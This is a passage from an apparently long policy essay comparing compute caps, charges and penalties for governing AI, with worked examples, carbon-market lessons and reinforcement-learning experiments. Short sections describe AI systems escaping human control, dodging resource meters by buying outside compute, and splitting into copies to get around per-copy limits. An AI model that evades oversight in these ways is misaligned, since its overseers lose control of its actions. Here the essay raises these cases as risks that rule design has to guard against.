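A regulator who finds this too complicated might use just one limit and one price. The regulator can combine them in two ways, which fail in opposite circumstances.

With a *price ceiling*, the regulator issues permits up to a cap but sells companies as many more as they want once the price reaches a set level. This protects companies if the cap turns out to be too tight. With a *charge under a hard limit*, companies pay for each unit they use and cannot exceed the limit at any price.

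Take the earlier threshold example, where passing 35 units causes an additional loss of 10,000. The table shows the loss under each rule.

| Rule | Each unit is worth a tenth of the estimate | The estimate is right | Each unit is worth ten times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30 | 540 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Charge of 40 | 0 | 0 | 8,460 |
| Cap of 30 with a price ceiling of 60 | 540 | 0 | 8,452 |
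| Charge of 40 with a hard limit of 34 | 0 | 0 | 266 |

The price ceiling fails when restraint matters most, because each unit is then worth so much that companies buy permits at 60 until they are using 47 units, far past the threshold. The hard limit stops them at 34, one unit short of the ideal, and the charge prevents worthless use when the resource turns out to be less valuable than expected.

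If there is no threshold and each unit is worth ten times the estimate, the ceiling loses almost nothing, whereas the charge with a limit of 34 loses about 1,800. The choice depends on whether the regulator is more afraid of forbidding valuable use or of allowing irreversible damage.

A *price floor* on permits gives the same result as combining a charge with a cap. If the regulator offers 34 permits but won't sell any for less than 40, companies buy none when the resource is nearly worthless, 30 when the original estimate of its value is right, and all 34 when it is worth ten times that estimate.

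Kaplow and Shavell's schedule could handle a known threshold by adding a fee of 10,000 for passing 35 units. Companies would then stop at 35, even in the high-value case. But the fee deters only a company that could pay it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The limit of 34 works because the regulator knows that the threshold is 35. If the threshold is really 28, companies cross it unless the resource turns out to be worth much less than expected. The combined rule then loses 9,994 if the estimate of value is right and 7,966 if each unit is worth ten times as much. The charge alone loses less in the high-value case, 6,160.

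Suppose the regulator knows only that the threshold is between 20 and 50 units, with every point in that range equally likely. Each unit beyond 20 then adds a one-in-30 chance of losing 10,000, or 333 in expected harm. The table averages net benefit over the same three cases for value, weighted equally.

| Rule | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Charge of 40 with a limit of 34 | 4,957 |
| Charge of 40 with a limit of 20 | 5,600 |
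| Charge of 60 with a limit of 31 | 6,044 |
| Charge equal to expected harm, with no limit | 6,045 |

The higher charge keeps companies at 20 units when value is as expected, where going further isn't worth the risk. When each unit is worth ten times as much, it lets them go on to 31. A charge equal to expected harm has the same effect without a limit, and the regulator doesn't have to know the possible values in advance. When the threshold could be almost anywhere, a hard limit adds nothing to a well-designed charge if the goal is to maximize average net benefit.

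Both of those rules, however, have a greater than one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold in the high-value case. Accepting that risk would be reckless if the loss were human extinction. The limit of 20 is the only rule in the table that never crosses the threshold, but it gives up about 445 in average net benefit. The regulator can set this safe limit only because it knows that the first 20 units are safe.

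### What carbon markets have shown

Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that when the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. If a cap allows more than companies want to use, it restrains nobody and permits become nearly worthless.

A price floor limits the damage from this mistake. In the earlier example of a cap that didn't bind, marginal value was only 50 − 2q. A floor of 40 would have cut use from 25 units to 5 and the loss from 204 to 104. A floor of 20 would have cut use to 15 and the loss to about 4. Even a floor set well below the expected price can therefore be valuable.

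The EU eventually tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. The market did not cause all of that fall, since wind and solar power also became much cheaper. But the scheme survived a bad start because regulators could reduce the supply of permits.

The EU manages the surplus with a reserve that holds back permits from auction when too many are in circulation and releases them when there are too few, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The reserve responds to the number of permits, so it doesn't guarantee any particular price. That number can also be misleading, because if companies save permits in expectation of a shortage, the reserve may respond by withholding more.

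The EU has permanently cancelled more than 3 billion permits from the reserve since 2023, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports. Until now it could cancel permits once the reserve held more than 400 million. In October 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to raise that threshold to 700 million. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that Parliament backed the change in November by 403 votes to 78. Up to 300 million more permits could stay in the reserve and later return to the market, which slightly loosens the long-run cap.

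A second EU market, for fuel used in buildings and road transport, will have something close to a price ceiling when it opens in 2028. Rules that ministers approved in October let the market's reserve release 40 million permits, up from 20 million, when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices (*EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Because the release is limited, the price can keep rising after companies have bought the extra permits.

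This kind of partial ceiling can be much safer than an unlimited one. In the threshold example, a regulator with a cap of 30 could limit the extra permits to four, at 60 each. In the high-value case, companies would buy all four and stop at 34 units. The loss would be 266, compared with 8,452 under the unlimited ceiling.

High permit prices also create pressure to loosen the cap. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes changes that would let companies keep free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036. Those credits would allow more pollution inside the market. A cap on AI could face stronger pressure and may not stay strict for long. In the high-value case, a company held at 34 units would pay up to 320 for one more, eight times the original charge.

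### Calero's layers for AI research

Calero, whose case for mixing caps and taxes appeared earlier, applies it to the computing that companies use for research and development. This computing produces better algorithms as well as new models. Calero puts it at about ten times the amount used in final training runs, though the estimate rests mainly on one company in one year. His proposal has three layers:

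| Layer | What it covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax | A company's research computing above an exempt amount | Slow the harms that grow gradually, while sparing small companies |
| Hard cap | A company's total research computing in a year | Keep progress slow enough to guard against sudden dangers |
| Limit on each training run | Computing operations in a single run | Stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model |

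Without the third layer, a company whose final training run normally takes a tenth of its research computing could make a run ten times larger without exceeding the annual cap. The limit also helps against cheating, because one enormous training run is harder to pass off as customer service than many small experiments.

Calero leaves the tax rates and both limits open, and he doesn't claim to know where dangerous abilities begin. He wants the cap to limit the rate of progress so that tests can catch those abilities as they emerge. This partly addresses the problem of the unknown threshold, since a company that moves in small steps may notice danger before it goes too far. But it works only if the tests give a warning before the harm happens, because otherwise slower progress just postpones the catastrophe.

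Calero would raise the cap for a company with an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that its plans are acceptably safe. A company that wants more computing would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety, but also to make its safety case look stronger than it is.

Limits on individual companies have other weaknesses, several of which Calero acknowledges. They restrain the leaders while followers catch up, and research published by one company can speed up the rest. A company might also split itself to get several allowances. The progressive tax gives companies another reason to split, as in the example of the large company that expanded from 20 units to 26. The rules would therefore have to treat related companies as one.

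To address job loss, Calero proposes a separate tax on using models, with higher rates for more capable ones. He is less confident about this tax. Regulators would struggle to rank models by capability, and if the tax were high, companies could switch to freely downloadable models and run them on their own machines.

Calero is also doubtful about tradable permits for AI. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but a computing operation in frontier research may be far more dangerous than one at a small start-up. If the start-up sold its permits to a leading laboratory, total computing would stay the same but the danger would rise.

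Christoph would keep trading but adjust for differences in risk between developers. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing. If the multipliers were accurate, a sale from a safe developer to a risky one would reduce the total amount of computing and need not add to the danger. If evaluators gave a developer a multiplier of two when its work was four times as risky as normal, that developer would pay half of what it should, and trading would move computing towards it. Christoph's market would still need Calero's limit on single training runs, because permits for total computing don't restrict the size of any one run.

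## Checking that companies, states and AI systems will respond

The calculations so far are based on the assumptions that users compare a charge with what another unit is worth to them, and that someone can count the units. If a company, or an AI agent working for it, has a budget of 2,000 for a resource and gets no credit for money left over, it may simply spend the whole budget. At a charge of 40 per unit it buys 50 units, as many as it would use with no rule. With a budget of 1,200, it buys 30. The charge then works as a cap, and whoever sets the budget decides how strict it is. A real cap has a different weakness, which is that it limits only the use that inspectors can see.

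### Developers who expect little harm

A government can charge for harm beforehand, using its own estimate, or wait and make the developer pay for whatever harm occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines both methods when the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. In the paper's model, the developer first sells an AI product either to everyone or to a small test group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. The developer then sells it to everyone or withdraws it. Harm to bystanders grows with the number of users, and the developer suffers no more of it than a single household.

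Making developers pay for the harm they actually cause works well if they and society agree about the risk. Suppose a product would earn 100, and society puts the chance that it will cause 2,000 of harm at 10 per cent. The expected harm is 200, so the product should stay off the market. A developer who puts the chance at 2 per cent expects to pay only 40 in damages and releases it.

Limited liability causes the same problem even without disagreement. If the developer can lose no more than the 100 it earned, a 10 per cent chance of disaster costs it only 10 on average. It therefore expects a profit of 90 from a product with an expected loss to society of 100.

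Charging 200 in advance would stop this release whatever the developer believes. Even if the law limits the charge to the developer's revenue, the developer has nothing to gain by selling. An advance charge fails at the testing stage, because optimists expect good news from a test, so they value it more and want to run it on too many people. With one plausible setting of the model, a developer who sees twice as much benefit in testing, relative to its cost, tests on four times as many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax more optimistic developers at a higher rate, but it can't observe their beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A single tax rate can only be right on average.

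Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator limit the number of people in the first test, then approve or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer at least as optimistic as society wants a test at least as large as the limit. If nobody could reverse a release, the regulator would instead allow or forbid it at the start. The economists cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing this kind of trial.

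Private beliefs about harm favour a limit here, whereas private knowledge about value favoured a charge in the earlier calculations. This result assumes that society's estimate of harm is right. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the limit blocks useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm perform well when developers know much more and disagree little. They also show that a tax with sudden jumps could do as well as their limit, but it would in effect be a cap, because it would confiscate the revenue of any developer who tests on the wrong number of people.

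The lesson is fairly encouraging for a charge on computing, which has two advantages over damages due only after a catastrophe. A company that pays for each unit as it uses it can't escape the charge through bankruptcy later, and its view of the danger hardly affects what it pays.

### What happens to safety work

Companies also use compute to make their models safer, and a charge or a cap may reduce that work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rival developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In their notation,

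p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, p is performance, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute produces safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When rivals are identical, a higher price for compute therefore makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α = β = ½ and a higher price makes a developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster halve both kinds of spending. That chance rises to 85 per cent if θ is 2 but falls to 77 per cent if θ is ½. Jensen and colleagues have some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain tests, but they have not measured θ,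 which determines the direction of the effect.

They also let the price differ between developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect by making the race closer. Even subsidising a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety.

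Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the number of competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stopped.

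UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, reports in its account of the research that extra resources may make the outcome safer when there are few firms. In such a market, a charge on compute could slow progress and still raise the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue both safety and new abilities. A cap on the number of firms would then be more useful than a charge on their compute, but it would also concentrate power in those firms.

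A regulator could instead require companies to spend more of their compute on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a company that devotes 50 per cent of its compute to stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. In a scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. Cutting research on stronger models as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. Slower research gives safety work more time, but it also exposes people to each dangerous level of ability for longer.

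Gan's probabilities come from an assumed scenario, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure the danger. The requirement would also be hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from other research is harder. A company could relabel other projects as safety research, and some real safety research also makes models more capable.

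### Taxing use, and hiding it

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues against Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model. Slesinsky hoped the tax would discourage people from leaving models running in unsupervised loops. Mowshowitz thinks it would do little for safety and might do harm, whatever revenue it raised.

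He objects that the tax falls on everyday use, which he considers fairly safe, and not on the training of stronger models. A fixed payment per request also encourages users to make fewer, longer requests to the most powerful model available. Since the price of computing keeps falling, a tax large enough to change behaviour would have to make up most of the cost of a request.

His other objections are about collecting the tax. A tax office can't easily see a company using its own model, or a student running a free model at home. An AI system that has escaped human control won't report its use to the tax office. Collecting a tax takes months, but an AI might do damage in hours. If AI becomes a major cost of doing business, countries that don't collect the tax will attract much of that business.

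The best reply to these objections is to tax something else and collect the tax earlier. Mowshowitz would prefer a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size, and he also suggests taxing chips. A company would pay the chip tax before using the chips, which removes the delay, and a tax in proportion to computing gives no reason to bundle requests. Chip sales also leave records that help inspectors find large users. Neither tax would stop an escaped AI system, but a cap wouldn't either if nobody could find the computer it was running on. The objections therefore apply more to taxing the wrong thing too late than to charging in general. One reader told Mowshowitz that liability law would work better than taxes, but liability has the weaknesses that Guerreiro and colleagues describe.

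Evasion affects a cap and a charge differently. In the original example, where marginal value is 100 − 2q at q units of use, a user who hides all its use raises it from 30 units to 50.

| Rule | User's gain from obeying | User's gain from hiding all use | Reward for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30, permits free and not for sale | 2,100 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Cap of 30, permits free and for sale at 40 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 1,600 |
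| Charge of 40 | 900 | 2,500 | 1,600 |

The cap gives the user less to gain from full evasion only if the user can't sell its permits. Otherwise, the user may secretly use the resource and sell all 30 permits to someone else.

The ranking changes when the resource is worth more than expected. Under the charge, hiding one unit never saves more than 40. Under the cap, the thirty-first unit is worth nearly 40 if the estimate is right, but nearly 400 if each unit is worth ten times as much. If inspectors catch one hidden unit in ten, a fine of 400 per unit would deter cheating under the charge, but in the higher-value case the cap would need a fine of almost 4,000. A cap on a resource whose value is growing quickly therefore needs inspections or penalties that increase with that value.

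### States that choose for themselves

Mowshowitz's worry about tax havens applies to any rule that stops at a border. When harm crosses borders, each state has reason to count only its own part of it. Suppose two equal states share the original example. Each gets a marginal value of 100 − 4x from its own use, x. The marginal harm is 10 + q, where q is their total use, and each state suffers half of it. A state that counts only its own harm will allow 19 units, at which point another unit is worth 24 to it and does 24 of harm at home. Total use is then 38 instead of the 30 that would be best for the two states together. A cap of 19 or a charge of 24 in each state would lead to this total, so both rules would be too lax.

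In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) asks which instrument such states will choose. If their uncertainties are independent, each state does best to apply the original test to its own slopes of marginal value and marginal harm, without needing to predict what the others will choose.

States that follow this rule can still make a poor choice for the world. In the earlier example with steep harm and two users, a charge lost 25 more than fixed quotas. If those users are states, each state's marginal value falls by 2 for each unit it uses, while the world's marginal harm rises by 3. A state that suffers half of the harm compares 2 with 1.5 and chooses a charge. If the two states acted together, they would compare 2 with 3 and choose quotas. The assumption of independent uncertainties is also doubtful for AI, since new algorithms spread between countries as well as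 between companies.

States could agree on both the amount and the instrument, but each would have to check on the others. A charge is especially easy to undermine. A government can collect 40 per unit from its own companies and return it through subsidies for electricity or data centres. Foreign inspectors would have to examine its whole budget to discover this. With a limit on chips, like the one in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can count machines instead of tracking subsidies.

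In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the most advanced AI. The countries can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. This condition gets harder to meet over time. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the most advanced existing AI faster, and the other has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. The figure depends on that example's assumptions, but the mechanism gives states a reason to limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

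### A penalty or a limit in an AI system's objective

In the original example, an AI system whose designer sets a limit of 30 units behaves like one with a penalty of 40 for each unit. More generally, let R(q) be the reward the system gets from using q units. Under a penalty, it chooses q to maximise

R(q) − λq,

where λ is the penalty per unit. Under a limit, it maximises R(q) subject to q ≤ d.

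The penalised system stops when the reward from another unit equals the penalty for it, so R′(q) = λ. The limited system stops at its limit, d, if more use would still add reward. Setting λ = R′(d) therefore makes both systems use the same amount, provided that marginal reward falls as use grows. With R(q) = 100q − q² and a limit of 30, λ = R′(30) = 100 − 60 = 40, as before.

Suppose the designer gets the scale of R wrong by a factor of ten. This is an easy mistake because the reward is only a number in a program, and giving ten points for a finished task often works as well as giving one. The penalised system stops where the mis-scaled marginal reward equals 40, but the true value to people hasn't changed.

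| Reward in the program | Use with a penalty of 40 | Use with a limit of 30 | Loss under the penalty | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of R | 0 | 30 | 1,350 | 0 |
| R | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times R | 48 | 30 | 486 | 0 |

The charge did far better than the cap in the earlier test, where each unit was worth either a tenth of the estimate or ten times as much as the estimate. Here the cap does better, because a change in the program's reward units gives no information about what the resource is worth. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the capped system's best plan. A charge is worth its risk only if the system's reward tracks real value, so that higher demand from the system is a sign that more of the resource would do some good.

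A penalty can also fail when its scale is right. If every unit adds the same amount to the reward, the system takes everything or nothing, like the company whose chips all earn the same, and no penalty makes it stop at 30. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove the same for a curved example. They minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. The best x within the limit lies between the two ends of that range, but no fixed penalty leads to it. A penalty below one for each unit of sin x makes π/2 the best choice, which breaks the limit, while a penalty above one makes it 0, which is far more cautious than necessary.

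They also argue that limits make accountability easier than penalties do. Anyone can check a limit of 30 and see if it is raised to 40. Lowering a penalty from 40 to 20 has the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for things a designer only wants to discourage, where there is no clear threshold.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer can also use the *Lagrangian* method, setting the limit and letting the training procedure find the penalty. The procedure raises the penalty when the system uses more than the limit and lowers it when the system uses less.

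In the example, a system facing a penalty of λ uses 50 − λ/2 units. The designer needs to know only the limit, which is 30 units. The penalty starts at zero and repeatedly rises by one for each unit used above the limit. Use falls from 50 to 40, 35 and then 32.5, and approaches 30 as the penalty approaches 40. If the programmed reward is ten times too large, use still approaches 30, but more slowly, as the penalty rises to near 400.

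However, the system exceeds that limit at every step along the way, and a procedure that reacts too strongly may never settle. If the penalty changes by five for each unit of excess or shortfall, it jumps from 0 to 100, falls back to 0 and repeats, while use alternates between 50 and nothing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe such swings in practice and reduce them by making the penalty also respond to how fast the excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) refines this further, but the refinement has so far been validated only in simulation. Even an adjustable penalty that settles smoothly is unsuitable if a single excess during training could do serious damage.

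### Experiments with penalties and limits

Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the score they earn. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with limits in simulated buildings. A controller had to keep rooms within a comfortable temperature range while keeping energy spending and carbon emissions low. The limit applied to discomfort, and energy was part of the cost, but a designer who wants to limit energy faces the same choice between a penalty and a limit.

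The first controller planned each step using a model of the building. Chen and colleagues gave it either a hard limit or a penalty for each degree outside the range, and changed nothing else. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | 30 training scenarios | 48 unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
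| Penalty weight of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The penalty weight that worked best on the training buildings was 10,000. Raising it tenfold did almost no damage, but cutting it tenfold did severe damage. The controller was penalized only for degrees *outside* the range, so once the penalty is high enough to keep the temperature inside, raising it further changes nothing. A penalty on every unit of use, like λq, lacks this protection, and setting it too high can stop useful activity altogether.

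The penalty weight that was best in training did 3.9 per cent worse than the hard limit in the unfamiliar buildings, because comfort cost more to provide in some of them. The hard limit needed no adjustment. Chen and colleagues also recalculated the scores with a much lower value for comfort. When comfort was worth less than it cost to provide, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28 per cent, so a limit set in the wrong place is a mistake even if the system obeys it perfectly.

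The second set of controllers had to learn from experience. One faced a fixed penalty and another an adjustable one. For the third, a *projection* replaced each unacceptable action with the nearest action that a model predicted would be acceptable. The table gives the average total loss after different amounts of training.

| Rule | 50,000 steps | 400,000 steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps | Discomfort at 3 million steps |
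|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 49.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Adjustable penalty | 93.2 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The projection kept people comfortable from the beginning but later wasted energy, for reasons Chen and colleagues haven't established. The adjustable penalty caused much more discomfort early on but ended with the lowest total loss. The controller trained with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement, although the penalty was about four times what should have been enough. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diluted because one score covered all the rooms in a building. They used a single simulator and had only two runs per method beyond 400,000 steps, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the fixed penalty's failure shows the risk of applying the equation λ =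 R′(d) to a system in training, since the equation describes a system that has already found its best plan.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, tested a limit closer to AI's own resource use, on the number of tokens a model writes while solving mathematics problems. They set an average budget of 2,000 tokens per answer and let the penalty for exceeding it adjust during training. On four sets of test problems, the original small model got 51.1 per cent right with an average of 5,176 tokens. After training with the budget, it got 50.3 per cent right with 2,462 tokens. A rival method with a fixed penalty coefficient got 47.2 per cent right with 3,277 tokens. Liu and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, and a different coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

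When Liu and colleagues penalised every token, the model drifted towards extremely short answers, so they penalised only the tokens above the budget. The trained model still exceeded its budget by 23 per cent on the test problems, some of which needed long answers. Anyone writing such a rule therefore can't assume that a model that meets a limit on average in training will meet it later on different work.

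Hard and easy problems also need different penalties per token, as *PACE* (2026) explains. If a correct answer earns one point and needs 10,000 tokens, any penalty above 0.0001 per token makes giving up the better choice. At that penalty, 500 wasted tokens on an easy problem reduce the score by only 0.05 points. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 improved accuracy on a fairly easy set of problems, but on a harder set every increase reduced it, from 24.9 per cent at the lowest setting to 23.1 at the highest. A budget for the average number of tokens per problem lets the model use more on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

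Ramirez and colleagues measured how hard it is to find the right penalty. They trained a simple classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of that target. The adjustable method instead needs a step size, which sets how quickly the penalty changes, and 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes. This method reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. A finer search would probably have found a good coefficient, but each attempt requires another training run.

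The penalty a designer sets may differ from the penalty the system learns from. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. A penalty weight of 0.01, the smallest tested, nearly eliminated contact with lava when the penalty was added directly to the reward. This is likely because the training compares several attempts and rescales the differences between their scores. If all the attempts reach the goal, their scores differ only in the lava penalty, and rescaling makes a tiny penalty count as much as a large one.

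### Faulty meters

Either rule can fail if the meter misses some of the system's use. If it counts only 80 per cent of the units used, a penalty of 40 per counted unit is effectively 32 per unit used, and use in the original example rises to 34. A limit of 30 counted units allows 37.5 actual units.

| Example | Share of use counted | Use under the penalty or charge | Use under the limit | Loss under the penalty or charge | Loss under the limit |
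|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 34 | 37.5 | 24 | 84 |
| Original | 50% | 40 | 50 | 150 | 600 |
| Steep harm | 80% | 54 | 37.5 | 1,152 | 113 |

If a meter undercounts use by a small percentage, use under a limit rises by about the same percentage. Under a charge that is the user's only cost, use rises by that percentage times the elasticity of demand, so a faulty meter raises use less under a charge than under a limit when the elasticity is below 1. The elasticity is ⅔ in the original example, where the penalty therefore does better, and 4 in the steep-harm example, where the limit does. The same arithmetic applies to a company's electricity meter.

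A system may also look for resources whose use the meter doesn't cover. If a designer counts only the operations on a company's own chips, the system can buy the same work from an outside service. Raising the penalty or lowering the limit makes the outside service more attractive. The designer also has to count what the system causes others to use on its behalf.

### One system, many copies

An AI system can divide its work among copies of itself or hire other agents. If two copies share the tasks in the original example and each has a limit of 30, they will use 50 units in total, the same as with no rule. A limit of 15 each would hold the total to 30, but only until the system starts a third copy. The limit has to apply to a single account that all the copies draw on.

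A constant penalty of 40 per unit still works after the split, provided that it applies to every copy. Each copy stops when its next unit is worth 40, which still happens at a total of 30. A penalty only on use above a budget kept Chen's planner and Liu's language model from being too cautious, but it fails here in the same way as a limit for each copy, because every new copy gets its own budget.

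*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how separate agents can share an adjustable penalty. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the penalty, raises it when its own results fall short of the requirement, and acts on the average of all the estimates. If one agent sees a shortage and estimates 80, while another sees none and estimates zero, both act on 40. If only one agent in a hundred estimates 80 and the rest estimate zero, they all act on 0.8. A common meter would show the total directly, but someone has to build it before the agents start work.

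## Allocating permits and dividing the proceeds

In the original example, a charge of 40 per unit cuts use from 50 units to 30 and collects 1,200 from the user. A rule can do either without the other. A cap with free permits reduces use but collects nothing, while taking a share of the user's income can collect nearly as much as the charge and leave use at 50 units.

### Why a share may restrain nobody

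Suppose the user must give other people 40 per cent of the value it gets from the resource. It keeps 0.6 × (100 − 2q) from each further unit, which stays above zero until q reaches 50, so it takes 50 units, as it would with no rule. Other people receive 1,000 and suffer 1,750 of harm. A 90 per cent share would bring them 2,250, but the user would still take 50 units.

Taking a share of the value reduces use when the user has costs that it can't deduct. So far, marginal value has meant a unit's value minus what the user pays for it. Now let 100 − 2q be the marginal value before that payment, and let each unit cost 20. With no rule, the user stops at 40 units. If it hands over 40 per cent of the value without deducting the cost, it stops where 0.6 × (100 − 2q) = 20, at 33.3 units. Reducing use to the best amount, 23.3 units, would require a share of 62.5 per cent. If the user can deduct the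 cost first, the 40 per cent applies only to profit, and use stays at 40 units.

How the government treats costs matters for AI because a company pays for its chips upfront and earns the money back over several years. If the government takes 40 per cent of those earnings without deducting the price of the chips, some purchases become unprofitable. Senator Sanders's bill, which would take company stock once, shouldn't affect how companies use the chips they already own. But it would discourage new purchases if companies expected the government to take more later.

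A share is most useful when nobody knows how valuable the resource will become. The table shows what the public receives from a 40 per cent share, a charge of 40 and an auction of 30 permits, with the units used in brackets. Acquisition costs are again zero, and the bidders know what the resource is worth.

| What is true | 40% share of value | Charge of 40 | Auction of 30 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
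| The estimate is right | 1,000 (50) | 1,200 (30) | 1,200 (30) |
| Each use is worth a tenth as much | 100 (50) | 0 (0) | 120 (30) |
| Each use is worth ten times as much | 10,000 (50) | 1,920 (48) | 12,000 (30) |
| There are ten times as many uses | 10,000 (500) | 12,000 (300) | 2,820 (30) |

When each use is worth ten times as much, the share brings in ten times as much money. The charge then brings in at most 2,000, because users want no more than 50 units at any price. Revenue from the charge keeps pace only when the extra value comes from additional uses. In that case, the charge raises 12,000 with 48,000 of harm, while the share raises 10,000 with 130,000 of harm.

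The auction does surprisingly well in the third row because bidders push the permit price from 40 to 400 while use stays at 30. This result depends on holding auctions often. If a government sold twenty years of permits today, it would receive only what bidders now expect the permits to be worth, and the winners would keep any unexpected gain in their value.

A rule-maker can also combine a charge with a share of the profit that remains after it. Taking the same fraction of profit from every plan doesn't change which plan is most profitable, so the share doesn't affect how much the user takes. With a charge of 40 and a 40 per cent share of the remaining profit, the user takes 30 units and pays 1,560 in total. If each use is worth ten times as much, the user takes 48 units and pays 11,136. The rule-maker can then set the charge according to the harm and the share according to what other people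 are owed. However, someone has to check the company's profits, which a company can move to a foreign subsidiary more easily than it can move a data centre.

### Free permits and auctions

Under a cap, the money from selling permits goes to whoever holds them first. In the earlier trading example, company A has a marginal value of 110 − 4q and company B has 90 − 4q. If neither can influence the price, A ends up with 17.5 permits and B with 12.5, at a price of 40 each, whether the regulator gives each company 15, gives all 30 to A or auctions all 30. If A gets them all free, B pays A 500. In an auction, the two companies pay the government a total of 1,200.

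Free permits don't keep prices down for customers. A company that uses a free permit gives up the 40 it could have earned by selling it, so it has the same reason to charge customers for the permit as a company that bought one. The 40 it saved by getting the permit free goes to its owners.

Regulators often hand out free permits according to past use, which encourages companies to use more before regulators count it. Suppose many small companies together have the original marginal value of 100 − 2q, and the regulator will divide 30 permits, worth 40 each, in proportion to this year's use. The companies then use 60 units this year, ten more than they would without the rule. At that level, each unit earns half a permit, worth 20, which offsets the 20 lost on the last unit. A company could increase its use this way by running chips on work worth less than the electricity it uses. The regulator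 can avoid the problem by basing permits on use in a year that ended before anyone expected a cap.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposed cap would require this choice too. Allocating permits by past use would give the most to the companies that have used the most computing, and a new company would have to buy all of its permits from established rivals.

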